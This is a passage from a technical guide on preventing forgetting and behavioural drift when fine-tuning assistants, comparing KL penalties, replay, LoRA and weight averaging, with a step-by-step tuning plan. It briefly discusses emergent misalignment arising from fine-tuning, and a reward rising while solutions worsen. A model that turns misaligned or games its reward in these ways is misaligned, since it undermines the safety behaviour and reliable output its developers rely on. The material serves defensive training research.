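The penalty on activation distance hardly affected misalignment or learning, even when its coefficient rose from 0.01 to 1. It was probably too weak at every setting to test the idea properly. The choice of activations may matter too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour and penalised the model only for strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent without hurting performance on the target task, but the misalignment returned in long training runs, apparently through other features or layers.

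### KL penalties and replay against forgetting

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Riemer, Miehling and colleagues tested the two methods separately and together. They trained Qwen2.5 assistants of four sizes with rank-32 LoRA on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Each task had only 1,000 examples.

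For replay, they added passages from a public collection of web pages, since the original pretraining data was unavailable. They measured forgetting as the average drop on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They scored the new tasks by how close the model's answers were in meaning to reference answers. The untrained models scored about 81 on this measure.

The table shows changes in points, averaged over seven random seeds. A negative number for forgetting means that the old skills improved.

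| Replayed passages per example | KL coefficient β | Forgetting, 1.5B model | Forgetting, 14B model | Forgetting, all sizes | New-task gain, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
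| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Without protection, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 68.3 to about 47.4 on the old tests, slightly below the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training used LoRA, and the number of weights trained was less than 0.5 per cent of the number in the model.

A KL penalty alone, with a β of 0.001, cut forgetting to 55 per cent of its original level without reducing what the models learned. Replaying one passage per example, without the penalty, cut it to 35 per cent. The two methods seem to remove different parts of the forgetting. If each removed the same share whether or not the other was present, using both would leave 19 per cent, or about 3.0 points, which is close to the measured 2.8.

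At a β of 0.01, the KL penalty alone removed nearly all the forgetting. Adding replay reduced forgetting by about one more point, but the new-task gain fell from 1.8 to 1.5. A developer who adds replay should therefore try a weaker KL penalty than the one that worked best alone.

The finding that larger models forget more is less certain. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in early runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. Marek and colleagues pretrained their own small models and found that the larger ones forgot less at the same pretraining loss. Neither study tested refusals.

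Replay on this scale also takes a lot of computation. One full-length passage per example doubles the training computation, and three quadruple it. Kaczér and colleagues needed only 5 per cent extra data, but they were protecting against one kind of failure, whereas Riemer and colleagues were trying to preserve general knowledge and skills.

### Choosing what to replay

Replay works best when it trains the model to keep its own behaviour. Plain replay trains the model to predict the next token of the old text. Marek and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty on the same text, which only penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier predictions.

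They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Plain replay of text from another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model also had to learn the style and content of that text. Riemer and colleagues found that plain replay of web text helped, but their models forgot far more without replay, so there was more forgetting to prevent.

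The model can also write the replay text itself. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract and Python code. A KL penalty on these passages worked as well as one on real text. Riemer and colleagues had also tried text written by the model, but found it too repetitive to help. The results may differ because the two groups generated their passages differently, so a developer should read a sample of the generated text before using it.

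For an assistant, it makes sense to replay conversations as well as general text. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a data mixture for adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. The mixture combined some of that data with new answers from the unmodified model, aimed at skills such as conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The company could likewise replay the original assistant's answers to refusal and translation prompts.

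A small amount of replay can also protect a skill during later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model that had learned to reason by training on repeated solutions lost 36.1 points when it was trained hard on general instructions. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier examples reduced the drop to 3.8 points.

Replay can't help a model that has no room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, then taught it more Spanish. Even with a KL penalty on replayed text, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. If a small, heavily trained assistant still forgets despite a strong penalty on replayed text, the only solution may be a larger model.

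### Which constraints work well together

Constraints are most useful together when they act on different prompts or correct different errors. For example, a KL penalty on mathematics problems limits changes in how the assistant does mathematics, while replaying refusals directly trains it to keep refusing, which the mathematics data doesn't do. A KL penalty on refusal prompts would also complement the mathematics penalty, because it acts on different prompts.

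A more cautious reward also combines well with a KL penalty, because it corrects scores instead of limiting drift. Coste and colleagues found that a much weaker penalty was enough when the reward came from a conservative ensemble. Gradient regularisation is closer to a substitute for the penalty, since Ackermann and colleagues used it without one.

Whether a KL penalty adds much to LoRA depends on the training data. In Rottman and colleagues' short mathematics runs, LoRA kept the model so close to the reference that the penalty added little. In the emergent misalignment experiments, LoRA alone left serious misalignment, which the penalty largely removed. Using both takes little extra memory.

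LoRA also combines well with a Fisher-weighted penalty. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each number in the adapter matters for old data and penalise changes to the important ones. When they trained a Llama model on mathematics, varying the penalty's strength produced a better trade-off curve than ordinary LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the cost estimates, the Fisher values would take 0.16 GB at rank 16, compared with 28 GB for storing one per model weight.

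The simplest version of the method estimates every Fisher value for A as zero, because B starts at zero and changing A therefore has no effect on the output at first. The penalty then applies only to B, so A can move freely towards directions in which the old behaviour is more sensitive.

L2-SP and weight averaging largely duplicate each other, because both shrink the weight change towards zero. In the earlier example with two weights, an L2-SP penalty with λ = 1 and averaging with α = 0.5 give the same model. Real training isn't that simple, but a developer who plans to average at the end can usually leave out L2-SP and avoid the runs needed to tune it. Early stopping and a larger β can also overlap, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

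Protecting specific directions, as Zhou and Xie's Fora does, offers a benefit that a general limit on distance doesn't, but it is worth doing only if the developer knows which skill is still getting worse.

### An order for adding and checking constraints

Adding one constraint at a time shows what each contributes and saves training runs. Testing every pair of four KL strengths and four amounts of replay takes 16 runs. Choosing the amount of replay first and then the KL strength takes eight. The company with the mathematics assistant could proceed as follows:

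1. **Measure the original model.** Run the mathematics, translation and refusal tests, along with some open-ended questions. Set aside part of each test for the final comparison, because repeated tuning on the same prompts makes the chosen settings look better than they are.

2. **Train without a constraint and save checkpoints.** Tune the learning rate first, either for LoRA or for full training. An early checkpoint may already be good enough. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the target task. Where the company can't get checkpoints, as with some commercial fine-tuning services, a lower learning rate is an alternative. It removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment in the same study.

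3. **Check the reward.** Read high-scoring solutions and compare a sample with human judgements. If the reward is rising while the solutions get worse, correct the reward or make it more cautious before adding anything else. Replay would preserve other skills but leave this error in place.

4. **Add replay for the skills that fell.** Start with about 5 per cent extra data, using answers from the original assistant. Test refusals on kinds of dangerous request that the replay doesn't include, since the model may otherwise learn to refuse only the kinds it practised. If general knowledge has fallen too, add general text with a KL penalty on it.

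5. **Add a small KL penalty on the training prompts if behaviour still drifts.** Try values such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and compare the old skills at equal mathematics scores. If mathematics stops improving while the solutions stay close to the original model's, the penalty is too strong. If neither score changes, it is too weak to tell the company anything.

6. **Average the result with the original weights.** Test several proportions, which needs no further training. Keep the average only if it improves the trade-off curve, and repeat the refusal test, because averaging can also undo improvements in safety.

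7. **Protect a particular skill in the weights.** If translation still suffers after all this, try a Fisher-weighted penalty or projection with translation examples, and then check that refusals haven't become worse.

At each step, the company should keep a constraint only if the improvement is larger than the variation between seeds. It should then remove one constraint at a time from the final combination, running each version with three seeds. A penalty that helped in step 5 may no longer matter after averaging in step 6, and removing it would save a reference pass in every later run.

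The company should also repeat the tests after any later training. Some test prompts should resemble the training data in format and subject, because a model that behaves well on ordinary questions may still misbehave in the setting where it learned the bad behaviour.
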